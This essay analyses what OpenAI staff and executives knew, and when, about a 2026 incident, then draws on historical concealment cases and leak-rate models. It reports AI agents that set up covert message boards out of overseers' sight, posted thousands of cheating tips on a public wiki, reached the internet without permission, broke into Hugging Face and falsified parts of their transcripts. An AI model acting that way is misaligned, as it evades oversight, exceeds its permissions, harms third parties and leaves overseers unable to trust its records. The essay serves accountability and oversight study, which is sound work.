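Compute records are equally unhelpful when the hidden activity takes place inside a known project. In 2026 OpenAI's leaders knew that the company was training and testing new models, but they may not have known how its AI agents behaved during that work. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left messages for one another, reached the internet without permission and, in July, broke into Hugging Face.

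There were two sets of events, and different people learned of them at different times, so "Did OpenAI know?" is too broad a question. One set took place on a message board that agents improvised inside OpenAI's network, and it ended in the attack on Hugging Face. The other took place on public websites, mainly a German-language programming wiki called DseWiki, where agents with ordinary web research tasks swapped tips on cheating. The researchers who found the wiki posts think a different model powered the wiki agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026).

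### Who learned what

The wiki dates come from the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers that published its findings on 4 September. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary sharply critical of OpenAI, lists most of them in order. The dates of events inside OpenAI come mainly from two documents it published on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report.

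| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it then |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a system inside OpenAI's network | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 24 May | Agents first write on DseWiki | Anyone who read the wiki |
| Late May | An agent uses the internal message board, and some agents reach the internet | One OpenAI team |
| 21–22 June | Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses open the wiki, and most posting ends | Probably somebody at OpenAI |
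| 27 June | A security alert leads to agents using the internal board during a test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and OpenAI takes the affected system offline | Incident leaders, who by OpenAI's account did not recognise the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July |
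| 19–20 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | Security staff, then executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | Congress and the public |
| 31 August | OpenAI answers questions from Congress without disclosing the wiki posts, according to Mowshowitz | |
| 4 September | Reuters and Nightingale publish the wiki story | Congress and the public |
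| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has reported the wiki incident | The Commission, on that day or earlier |

The agents' transcripts recorded much of this as it happened. During the attack, one agent wrote that its actions were "potentially outside intended scope", and a few others declined to take part. But no agent alerted a human, according to Representative Casar's office. OpenAI therefore had the information from the start, in logs that nobody had read. That could support a claim that OpenAI should have known, but not a claim that anyone there did know.

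### The visits in June

The wiki's server records are the best evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew of the wiki posts early. Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI appeared on 21 and 22 June, and posting dropped off on 22 June after its busiest week. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that Nightingale took this as a sign that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down.

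An internet address identifies a network, but it doesn't show who was using it. The visitor could have been an employee, a program that collects web pages, or another agent. Much of the agents' traffic came from Microsoft's cloud servers, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Visits from OpenAI's own addresses therefore look like they came from someone or something else. An employee who opened the site could hardly have missed the connection to OpenAI, since about half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher".

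The timing makes a coincidence less likely. If the posting was equally likely to end on any day in a 30-day period, whatever OpenAI did, the chance of it ending on one of the two days of the visits was 1 in 15. If an employee had found the posts and acted, that chance might be two in three, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone who had thought it 25% likely that an employee found and stopped the agents should raise that to about 77%.

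These inputs are guesses, and 1 in 15 is probably too low for the chance of a coincidence. The visits came in the wiki's busiest week, when an automated program was also most likely to come across the site. The wiki's moderator was deleting pages then, which may have driven the agents away. If the chance of a coincidence were 1 in 5, the probability would rise only to about 53%.

The posting didn't end completely, since the technology website tbreak reports a few more edits into early July. The agents also used other sites. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, by Satter and Seetharaman, reports that one investigator counted 18 more between May and July, and Nightingale counted 23. Reuters could not verify each one, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten. If an employee did stop the agents on 22 June, that person may have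 ended one task without realising how widespread the behaviour was.

Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters around 9 September that OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the posts several days earlier, so it had evidently not contacted him even when it certainly knew about them. Its silence in June is therefore not evidence either way about whether it knew then, even though a company that finds its agents on somebody's website would normally tell the owner.

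Somebody at OpenAI therefore probably knew of the wiki posts by late June. This is only weak evidence that executives knew, because an engineer who notices strange traffic may regard it as one more bug and can usually stop the task without asking anyone senior.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI has disclosed more about the message board inside its own network. The team that noticed it in late May saw both the messages and the unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the board during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and advised that the test did not need to stop. After the second alert, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board as a side effect. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

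The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate if "OpenAI" means the company. A team saw the signs in May, and on-call staff saw them in June. OpenAI maintains that neither the board's existence nor its significance was "apparent to the leaders responsible" for handling the July outage.

That wording is narrower than it may seem. A fact may not be apparent to a manager even if they received a report containing it. "Leaders" in this sentence probably means the managers who run security incidents, which leaves out the chief executive, the board and whoever supervised the team that noticed the messages in May. An investigator would want to check whether the incident record from 27 June mentioned the message board, and which managers could open the record on 5 July.

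OpenAI admits that staff saw the danger twice and that testing went on. That admission hurts the company, so it deserves more trust than the part of OpenAI's account that protects more senior people by placing the failure below them.

OpenAI's two accounts also differ on the early signals. According to the technical report, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but according to the shorter post published that day, they "should have" done so. "Should have" comes close to admitting constructive knowledge, at least for those who received the alerts, whereas "could have" means only that somebody had the information.

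On 17 July, OpenAI's security staff seem not to have known yet that the company's agents were behind the attack. They contacted Hugging Face that day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Had they known, this would have been a foolish risk, because Hugging Face had its own records of the attacker. On 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible.

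From then on it is fairly clear what executives knew. Teams reported to "executive leadership" regularly throughout the response, according to the technical report, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. Executives' knowledge before that date is less certain. OpenAI had programs that checked many of its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The executives who answered the staff emails about monitoring had at least heard that it was inadequate, but they may not have known that these tests ran without it.

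### "Weeks ago"

Most of the evidence about what senior people knew of the wiki comes from anonymous sources. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people told them that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at what its agents had done, but had met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

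Retellings have made these claims stronger. In Nolan's account for Fortune, the sources are employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The Reuters article refers only to people "familiar with the matter" and doesn't mention executives pressing anyone. It also doesn't establish that the "officials" who knew were executives.

The date of the visits doesn't match the date given by the sources well if both refer to the same people. By 4 September, 75 days had passed since the visits, which most people would call "months ago". An employee may have found the posts in June and told few others, and more senior staff may have learned of them in late July or August, when OpenAI was searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. This is only a guess, but it fits how news of the internal message board spread.

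OpenAI told Reuters that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". This denial covers only the legal team, so it leaves open whether others resisted a wider investigation, perhaps including outside lawyers, who had a central part in the response to the Hugging Face attack. The spokesperson added that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that incident's report, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith. OpenAI also said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen.

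The company's own statement on 5 September is better evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints it in full. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "considered" the wiki posts a case of misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) much like those it had already made public. The past tense suggests that someone at OpenAI had assessed and classified the posts before the story broke. But OpenAI may have been describing a judgement it made the day before, and it did not say who made it. OpenAI did not immediately reply when asked what it had known and why it waited, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

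The statement also offers an innocent explanation. OpenAI had historically treated misalignment as a research question to write about in technical publications, and had already described agents using the internet in unintended ways. If staff treated the wiki posts as research, nobody would have had to decide to hide them, and executives might never have heard of them. An investigator could test this by finding out when someone classified the incident as research and whether they compared it with the earlier examples. A classification dated in June would support OpenAI's explanation, while one dated 4 September would look more like a justification after the event.

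The statement makes it likely that some leaders knew of the general problem before July, because companies seldom publish safety documents about a new model without senior approval. That knowledge would be relevant to whether they were reckless, but it is not evidence that they knew of this wiki.

Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, wrote that she doubted the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki posts. She may be right, since publicity could have forced a pause in testing. But on 27 June the on-call staff already knew that agents were using an unauthorised message board in the test that led to the attack, and they let it continue. Telling more people inside OpenAI about the wiki posts might not have changed that decision.

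### What OpenAI told Congress and the European Commission

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI replied on 31 August. Casar's colleague Pat Ryan says that he and Casar asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Mowshowitz argues that question 13 of the letter covered such cases clearly enough to make the reply a cover-up.

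Casar's follow-up letter quotes a footnote in the reply that acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May". This could refer indirectly to the wiki, but it could equally refer to the message board inside OpenAI, which also began in May and which OpenAI had described publicly five days before. Someone who had never heard of the wiki might have written the same footnote, so it is only weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew.

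The drafts of that letter would be much better evidence. In the Uber case, investigators showed what Joseph Sullivan knew by comparing his staff's draft with the version he sent. If an early draft of OpenAI's reply mentioned the wiki and a later one didn't, whoever removed the passage knew about the posts and chose not to tell Congress. If no draft mentioned them, the people who wrote the reply may not have known, and investigators would need to find out who prepared it and whom they asked.

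On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI to explain how it had "failed to notice" nearly 20,000 covert messages over several weeks. Mowshowitz accuses the company of noticing and staying silent. These accusations conflict only if they cover the same dates. Quite possibly, nobody at OpenAI noticed for the first four weeks, then somebody did, and the public didn't hear for another ten weeks.

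The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived in August, someone at OpenAI knew of the posts before Reuters published and thought them serious enough to report to a regulator. OpenAI would also have told the Commission while leaving Congress uninformed, as Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, suggested. If the report arrived on 5 September, the date would show nothing about earlier knowledge. The report may also contain OpenAI's own date for when it learned of the posts, because EU deadlines start when a company becomes "aware".

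### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, to examine the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- OpenAI fixed the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later.
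- The events during training in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's investigation process were all out of scope.
- The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned two, and OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps that they had pointed out.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, the company removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

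METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting reviewers had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The review is good evidence about the agents. The team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. It also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. But the review didn't cover how OpenAI's staff detected and handled the incident, so it can't help to establish what any executive knew, either to clear OpenAI's leaders or to implicate them.

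The data OpenAI supplied began on 26 June, four days after most of the wiki posting ended. An ordinary explanation for the date is that agents first gained administrator access to the system hosting the internal board that day. Critics find the timing suspicious, and Blumenthal's office asked why OpenAI had supplied data for only a limited time. The date would be evidence of concealment only if whoever chose it knew about the wiki at the time. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms made an independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, said that such groups depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

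According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. An official inquiry could demand evidence that METR was not free to examine, such as the incident record of 27 June and the instructions given to the people who replied to Casar.

### Discovery lags and the base rate

Discovery lag, the time between an event inside a company and the day someone responsible learns of it, varied greatly at OpenAI.

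| Event | Began | OpenAI staff noticed | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal message board | 12 May | After about 14 days | After 85 days |
| Wiki posts | 24 May | Probably after 28 days | After 103 days |
| Agent spends from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | After 67 to 96 days | After about 110 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | After 9 days | After 5 days; OpenAI's role after 10 |

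The lag for the message board was 14 days if the team that saw it in May counts as responsible. If only the leaders who handled the July outage count, the lag was at least 54 days, because they had not recognised the board by 5 July. An investigator who reports a lag should therefore say whose discovery ended it.

The wallet case comes from a web page where OpenAI has listed incidents of agent misconduct since the Hugging Face attack. By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents, dated from January to 6 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most took place in May or June. Forlini writes that OpenAI "did not discover or disclose them until months later", which doesn't separate incidents that nobody had found from those that staff had found but not published.

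The information is more exact for the four most recently added incidents. All four happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, which OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

These cases suggest a low base rate for executives knowing of an incident at the time. If nobody at OpenAI knew of three out of four incidents for more than a month, executives could have known of at most one in four within a month. News of the incidents that staff noticed often did not reach executives, as with the message board. If half of those incidents reached an executive within a month, the base rate would be about one in eight.

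Four incidents are a very small sample, and the half is a guess. The page includes only what OpenAI has found and chosen to publish. Undiscovered incidents would lower the base rate, and incidents that executives knew about but kept off the page would raise it. OpenAI also supplies the discovery dates. A late date supports its executives' claim not to have known, but it also makes the company's monitoring look poor.

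Other companies' records may differ from OpenAI's. Representative Casar asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and his office reports that Anthropic did not address the question in its reply. The one-in-eight figure applies only to agents' misconduct inside known projects. Projects that employees hide from their managers are a different case, because those employees know what is happening.

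The base rate also depends on the month. In June executives received no regular reports about agents escaping their limits, and few people at OpenAI seem to have been looking for them. After 20 July teams were briefing executives regularly on the Hugging Face attack, and investigators were searching the company's records for related activity. An executive who almost certainly knew nothing of the wiki on 22 June could quite easily have heard about it by mid-August. The case that OpenAI's leaders concealed the posts is therefore much stronger for August than for June.

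## How a project stays hidden from leaders, and for how long

OpenAI's executives missed its agents' messages without anyone having to plan it, because few people were looking. Staff who deliberately hide a project from their leaders have to keep colleagues out, describe the work as something harmless and avoid awkward questions, and all of this leaves traces. The best-documented examples come from government, because legislators can make officials testify under oath.

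### Keeping the circle small

Between 1960 and 1965, officers of the CIA, the US foreign intelligence agency, plotted to kill Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, working for part of that time through organised-crime figures. The fullest account is *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), for which the Senate's Church Committee took more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony.

The plotters relied on compartmentalisation. Sheffield Edwards, the CIA's head of security, wrote in 1962 that only six people had known of the plan involving the crime figures. In 1967, the CIA's inspector general put the number at thirteen.

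John McCone, who became director of the CIA in November 1961, testified that he first heard of this plan in August 1963, after it had ended. His predecessor, Allen Dulles, had briefed him ten or twelve times during the handover, but McCone said they never discussed assassination. Edwards and another officer who ran the plan testified that they hadn't told McCone either, and Edwards said he "did not want to involve him". Richard Helms, who was in charge of covert operations for most of that period, didn't recall telling McCone and was surprised that he hadn't, but he also testified that McCone was as deeply involved as everyone else.

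These men had a reason to share the blame with their former chief, so their admissions are fairly good evidence that McCone didn't know. If he didn't, he ran the CIA for 21 months without hearing that his officers had recruited gangsters to kill Castro.

The secrecy left a gap in the CIA's approval records. The Special Group, a group of senior officials, was supposed to approve covert operations, but the CIA officers decided not to tell it about this one. One officer answered to a version of that group for his other work on Cuba, but not for his task of developing a means of assassination. An investigator at an AI company can look for the same pattern. If a researcher has sent nine of her ten projects to the safety reviewers, the investigator needs to find out why she didn't send the tenth.

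Outsiders may also notice a secret project's side effects. In late 1960 the FBI discovered an illegal wiretap in Las Vegas and traced it to Robert Maheu, the CIA's go-between with the crime figures. Maheu told the FBI to ask Edwards. Edwards gave a vague explanation, but it left the FBI with a written record of a CIA link to a crime boss. By May 1962 the Attorney General, Robert Kennedy, knew that the operation had involved an assassination attempt. At an AI company the equivalent might be a complaint from another team about missing chips, or a question from a supplier about an unfamiliar account.

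### Arrangements for not telling

The CIA originally practised "plausible denial" so that the United States could disown a covert operation if a foreign government discovered it. According to the Church Committee, officials extended the practice to protect the president and his senior staff from their own subordinates' work. Subordinates no longer told their superiors everything, and both spoke in hints.

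Edwards said he briefed Dulles on the plot in the autumn of 1960. According to the inspector general's account, he avoided "bad words" and described "an intelligence operation" that would pass from A to B to C, and Dulles nodded. The inspector general concluded that Dulles could hardly have misunderstood, given who was in the room. But one of the officials who wrote that account later testified that avoiding the bad words made it less likely that Dulles had understood.

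Edwards told the FBI in May 1961 that Dulles was completely unaware of his contact with Maheu, but in 1975 he testified that Dulles had approved the project. Richard Bissell, who ran covert operations in 1960, supposed that Edwards had been protecting Dulles when he spoke to the FBI. That is plausible, but if Edwards lied to protect Dulles in 1961, he could also have lied to protect himself in 1975, when Dulles was dead and could not contradict him.

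The committee had even more trouble establishing what presidents knew. President Eisenhower expressed strong concern about Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese leader, at a meeting in August 1960. One staff member who was there believed he had heard an order to kill Lumumba, but other officials' testimony tended to contradict this. The committee thought it likely that Dulles took Eisenhower's words as permission. It also noted that people experienced in covert operations might have taken urgent language to mean killing, while others might not have.

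The committee therefore left two possibilities open. CIA officers may have acted without clear authority, or a president may have given an order that nobody can now find. The lack of a written order is about equally likely in either case, because under a working system of deniability nobody writes such an order down.

Investigators can instead look for questions that an uninformed leader would have asked, though these can be ambiguous too. In 1970 President Nixon wanted to stop Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, and the CIA encouraged Chilean officers who were planning a coup. Some of the plotters fatally wounded the army's commander, General René Schneider, while trying to kidnap him. On 20 October, two days before that attempt, CIA headquarters asked its officers in Chile for news of an earlier kidnap plan because it had to answer "queries from high levels".

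Thomas Karamessines, a senior CIA official, took this to mean that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, knew of the plan and wanted to hear the result. Kissinger thought the cable showed the opposite, and testified that nobody had told him anything after 15 October. Both men were reconstructing events five years later. Kissinger said his calendar showed no conversation with Karamessines between 15 and 19 October, but the committee had no access to the calendar.

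The committee also lacked documents it didn't know about. The administration had assured the committee that it had all the relevant papers, but the CIA had withheld records of $35,000 in "hush money" for Schneider's killers, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents. An AI company's assurance that an investigator has everything also deserves caution, especially if the people who gathered the documents were involved in the project.

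### Poindexter and the president

Most officials accused of keeping a leader in the dark deny it. John Poindexter said openly that he had done it on purpose.

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the White House's National Security Council staff, sent about $4 million of the proceeds to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels to whom Congress had cut off military aid. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, approved the diversion. In testimony to Congress in July 1987, which Brown University has put online, he said, "I made a very deliberate decision not to ask the President". He wanted Reagan to be able to deny knowing about the diversion if it leaked. He said he told nobody except North for about nine months, until November 1986.

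Poindexter also said he very likely would have told Reagan if Reagan had asked, and that he was sure Reagan would have approved. A subordinate who thinks like this can hide something from a leader while believing he is carrying out the leader's wishes. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House committee, objected that Poindexter had denied Reagan the chance to make probably the most fateful decision of his presidency (*Text of Hamilton View*, Los Angeles Times, 1987).

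The arrangement left plenty of traces, which Lawrence Walsh, the prosecutor whom judges appointed to investigate the affair, described in the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*:

- Poindexter, a computer expert, had set up a private message channel that bypassed the staff who normally screened messages between North and himself.
- In late November 1986, as the affair became public, Poindexter deleted 5,012 messages and North deleted 736. The White House routinely kept back-up tapes for two weeks, and the agency that ran the system held on to them, so investigators recovered most of the messages.
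- Poindexter destroyed the only signed copy of a document in which Reagan had retroactively authorised the CIA's part in a 1985 arms shipment.

North had also written memos recommending that somebody brief the president and seek his approval. He shredded his copies, but Justice Department investigators found one he had missed, according to Time's *The Admiral Takes the Hit*. North said he never knew whether Reagan had seen them, and Poindexter could not recall receiving any. The surviving memo is good evidence that North expected Reagan to know, but it does very little to show that Reagan knew.

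Poindexter's testimony is weaker support for Reagan than it first appears. A loyal aide who had told the president might have testified the same way, and Congress had granted Poindexter immunity, so prosecutors could not use his admissions against him. But he did accept the blame for a decision that cost him his career.

At his 1990 trial, Poindexter argued that Reagan had approved his actions. This was not quite a reversal, because by then the charges concerned hiding things from Congress, not the diversion. A jury convicted him on five counts, but an appeal court overturned the convictions the next year because of the immunity.

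Reagan always denied knowing that money from the Iranian arms sales was diverted to the Contras. Two senior officials testified that the news shocked him. In *President Reagan*, Independent Counsel Walsh found no direct evidence that Reagan knew and concluded that nobody could prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Walsh still doubted that Reagan would have tolerated repeated insults from Iran in 1986 unless he knew that the sales were paying for the Contras. But Reagan was also trying to free American hostages, which might have been reason enough.

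Reagan certainly knew about other secret money. Saudi Arabia gave the Contras $32 million, far more than any other source, and the Saudi king promised him part of it in person. The claim that Reagan "knew about the secret funding" is therefore correct for the Saudi money, but it is a guess for the Iranian money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Final Iran-Contra Report Refuses to Exonerate Reagan*, the majority on Congress's committees argued that he should have known of the diversion, but left open whether he did.

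### Misleading descriptions

People can also hide a project from a leader by describing it to her falsely. The Contras received some of their money through a tax-exempt American charity, the National Endowment for the Preservation of Liberty. Reagan met its officials and large donors and thanked them. He said in sworn answers that his briefing papers had led him to think the charity campaigned for public support. According to Walsh, about $1.7 million of private donations passed through it to accounts that North controlled, and North asked its donors for money to buy weapons.

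Two accounts of a White House meeting in May 1986 differ on how far Reagan believed this description. Alan Fiers, a CIA official, remembered him asking, "Can't some of Ollie's people help out?", referring to Oliver North. In the official minutes, Reagan asked about "the private groups who pay for ads for the contras". If Fiers was right, Reagan connected North with the private money. The minutes suggest only that he had accepted what was in his briefing papers. Fiers gave his account five years later, but whoever wrote the minutes may have tidied up the president's words.

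The charity's accounts could have exposed the false description sooner, because the charity bought less advertising than its income would have paid for. At an AI company, an investigator can similarly compare a project's stated purpose with what it produced. If a budget lists a project as "customer support tools" and no customer ever received any, somebody should be able to explain where the work went. By Volkswagen's account, the software change was so small that its engineers needed no false budget line.

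A misleading part number confused investigators at General Motors (GM) for years. GM sold small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock could cut the engine while the car was moving, and the airbags would then fail to open. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate committee that investigators could not understand why accidents differed so much between cars built before and after the 2008 model year, since the records showed the same switch in both.

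The engineer later told GM's safety staff that he had never changed the switch. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, said this was untrue but did not tell the senators why the engineer had said it. In 2013 an expert working for a crash victim's lawyer took two switches apart and found that they differed.

The trace was an unexplained change in the accident figures. AI companies can look for similar changes. If a model's behaviour changes in March but its version number doesn't, comparing the stored files from February and April will show whether somebody replaced the model.

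### Bad news that loses its force

Apart from an engineer's change to the ignition switch without a new part number, Valukas found little deliberate concealment at GM. Many employees knew about the faulty switch, but for about a decade the knowledge did not reach anyone who acted on it.

GM's engineers knew that the cars could stall, but did not regard this as a safety problem. In 2004 and 2005 the people investigating it didn't understand that the airbags would fail as well. Several committees therefore discussed whether a repair was worth its cost, which would have been reasonable for a defect that didn't affect safety. By 2007 people outside GM had connected the ignition switch to the airbag failures. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning of punitive damages, but the investigation still made little progress. GM recalled the cars ten months after an expert took the switches apart.

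The early classification probably did the most damage. A manager who hears "a stalling complaint, not a safety issue" gets a conclusion without the facts needed to question it. Each summary above her will be shorter and may include only that conclusion. At an AI company, a tester might report that a model erased its own activity log during a test. Her manager records "logging fault during test", and the monthly report to executives counts it among 14 minor faults. Every statement is defensible, but the executives don't learn that the model erased its log.

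Managers can soften a warning without any bad intent. If each of four managers has a 70% chance of passing it on at full strength, it has only about a 24% chance of reaching the top intact. As with the drafts in the Uber case, investigators should find the first version that leaves out the danger and ask what its author had read.

GM's meetings made things worse. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from an association of former US prosecutors, quotes Valukas on the "astonishing number of committees" that considered the switch. He could not work out who had made the decisions. According to GM Authority (2014), staff also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done and then did nothing. In minutes, this would show up as the same action listed month after month with nobody's name beside it.

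Valukas concluded that top officials, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, knew few details of the defect, according to Insurance Journal (2014). His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents, but GM had hired him, and his firm already worked for the company. Barra said he had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts (DBusiness, *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*), and 15 people lost their jobs.

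The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges and left out material showing that GM's highest managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If that is right, the early classification is harder to excuse, and managers who knew of the stalling had less reason to treat it as a question of cost. But it would not show that they knew about this switch.

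The GM and Iran-Contra cases could look similar from the top, since leaders in both could say that nobody had told them. But in Iran-Contra a few people kept the facts in a private channel and destroyed records when discovery was near, whereas at GM the facts were in ordinary databases and committee papers, where anyone who asked the right question could have found them.

### How long secrets last

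The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of its members covered 1,921 frauds that employees, managers and owners had committed against their own organisations. Half of the frauds had lasted more than 12 months before anyone detected them. Tips exposed 43% of all the cases, far more than any other method.

Those figures leave out frauds that nobody caught. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many there are by studying the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms. Its former clients then came under closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had already begun.

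To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the extra scrutiny exposed fraud at 6% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 2% of similar companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny exposed at most a third of it. The share may be lower, because even close scrutiny misses some frauds.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). At these rates, about ten of every 100 such companies would be committing fraud in a given year, and outsiders would ever learn of about three.

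These numbers do not apply directly to hidden projects. Executives themselves often commit securities fraud, so the study mainly measures how well leaders hide things from outsiders. The examiners' survey is closer to staff hiding work from their leaders, but theft leaves money missing, whereas an unauthorised training run may not. If two-thirds of employees' frauds also go undetected, the 12-month figure covers only the third that were caught and understates how long a typical fraud stays hidden.

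### A formula for leaks

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, proposed a way to calculate how long a secret can last in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). His formula is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the probability that somebody has exposed the secret within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the probability that a given person among them exposes it in a year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that all N people keep the secret for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The rest of the formula extends this over t years.

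Grimes's lowest estimate of p, the chance that a given person talks in a given year, was about 4 in a million. For 20 people over one year, L, the chance that at least one of them talks, is 1 − 0.999996^20, or about 0.008%. For 1,000 people, it is about 0.4% a year, or about 2% over five years.

Those figures imply that almost any company could keep almost any secret, but they depend heavily on p. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over faulty FBI forensic evidence. The FBI case gives a value of about 245 in a million, some 60 times higher than the one behind those figures.

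| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure if p is 4 in a million | If p is 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2% | 66% |

The low estimate is doubtful because Grimes counted roughly the agency's whole staff, 30,000 people, as knowing the secret. It is the value of p at which that many people have an even chance of exposing a secret within six years. If only 300 of them knew about the surveillance, p would be about 100 times higher. On the other hand, the choice of cases makes the estimate too high, since the three cases exclude every secret that has never come out, and nobody can say which error is larger.

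The formula simplifies by capping the rate of exposure at once a year, which hardly matters for small groups. Multiplying together each person's chance of keeping quiet in each year gives the same 0.008% and 2%, but 71% instead of 66% for the last entry in the table. The formula in this form also assumes that N stays constant, although people join and leave projects. The journal published a correction to the paper, so anyone who reuses its other results should take them from the corrected version.

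The larger problem is that the formula treats people as identical and assumes they decide independently whether to talk. In practice, one angry engineer may be more likely to talk than 500 contented ones, and once one person speaks, others often follow. The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as the FBI's discovery of the Las Vegas wiretap.

Grimes also modelled exposure to the public, which is different from a leader finding out. An employee who would never call a newspaper may mention a project to the chief executive in a lift. Leaders are therefore likely to hear of most staff secrets sooner than the formula suggests. The formula is a better guide to secrets that the leaders share, but even there it supports only the conclusion that small groups keep secrets much longer than large ones.

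### Fewer witnesses at AI companies

For years, many people could have noticed a hidden project at OpenAI. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it kept most of its code in a single repository. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all its code or critical details of its models.

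According to the same sources, some employees had long regarded this openness as a security risk, with good reason. But the openness also made it harder to hide a project from colleagues. If all of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees knew about a project, the formula gives a 49% chance of exposure within a year, with p at 245 in a million. If access controls cut the number who knew to 25, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Both figures are very rough, and the first is much too high for code that all employees could open but most never did. The same report describes the shared store as dense and complicated, though an AI agent can now search it quickly.

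OpenAI has been tightening its security since the summer. One of Reuters' sources said that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to this work. Stricter access controls leave investigators with fewer witnesses but better records, because a restricted data store needs a list of who may open it. Investigators can check whether the chief executive and the safety reviewers were on that list, and who removed anyone no longer on it.

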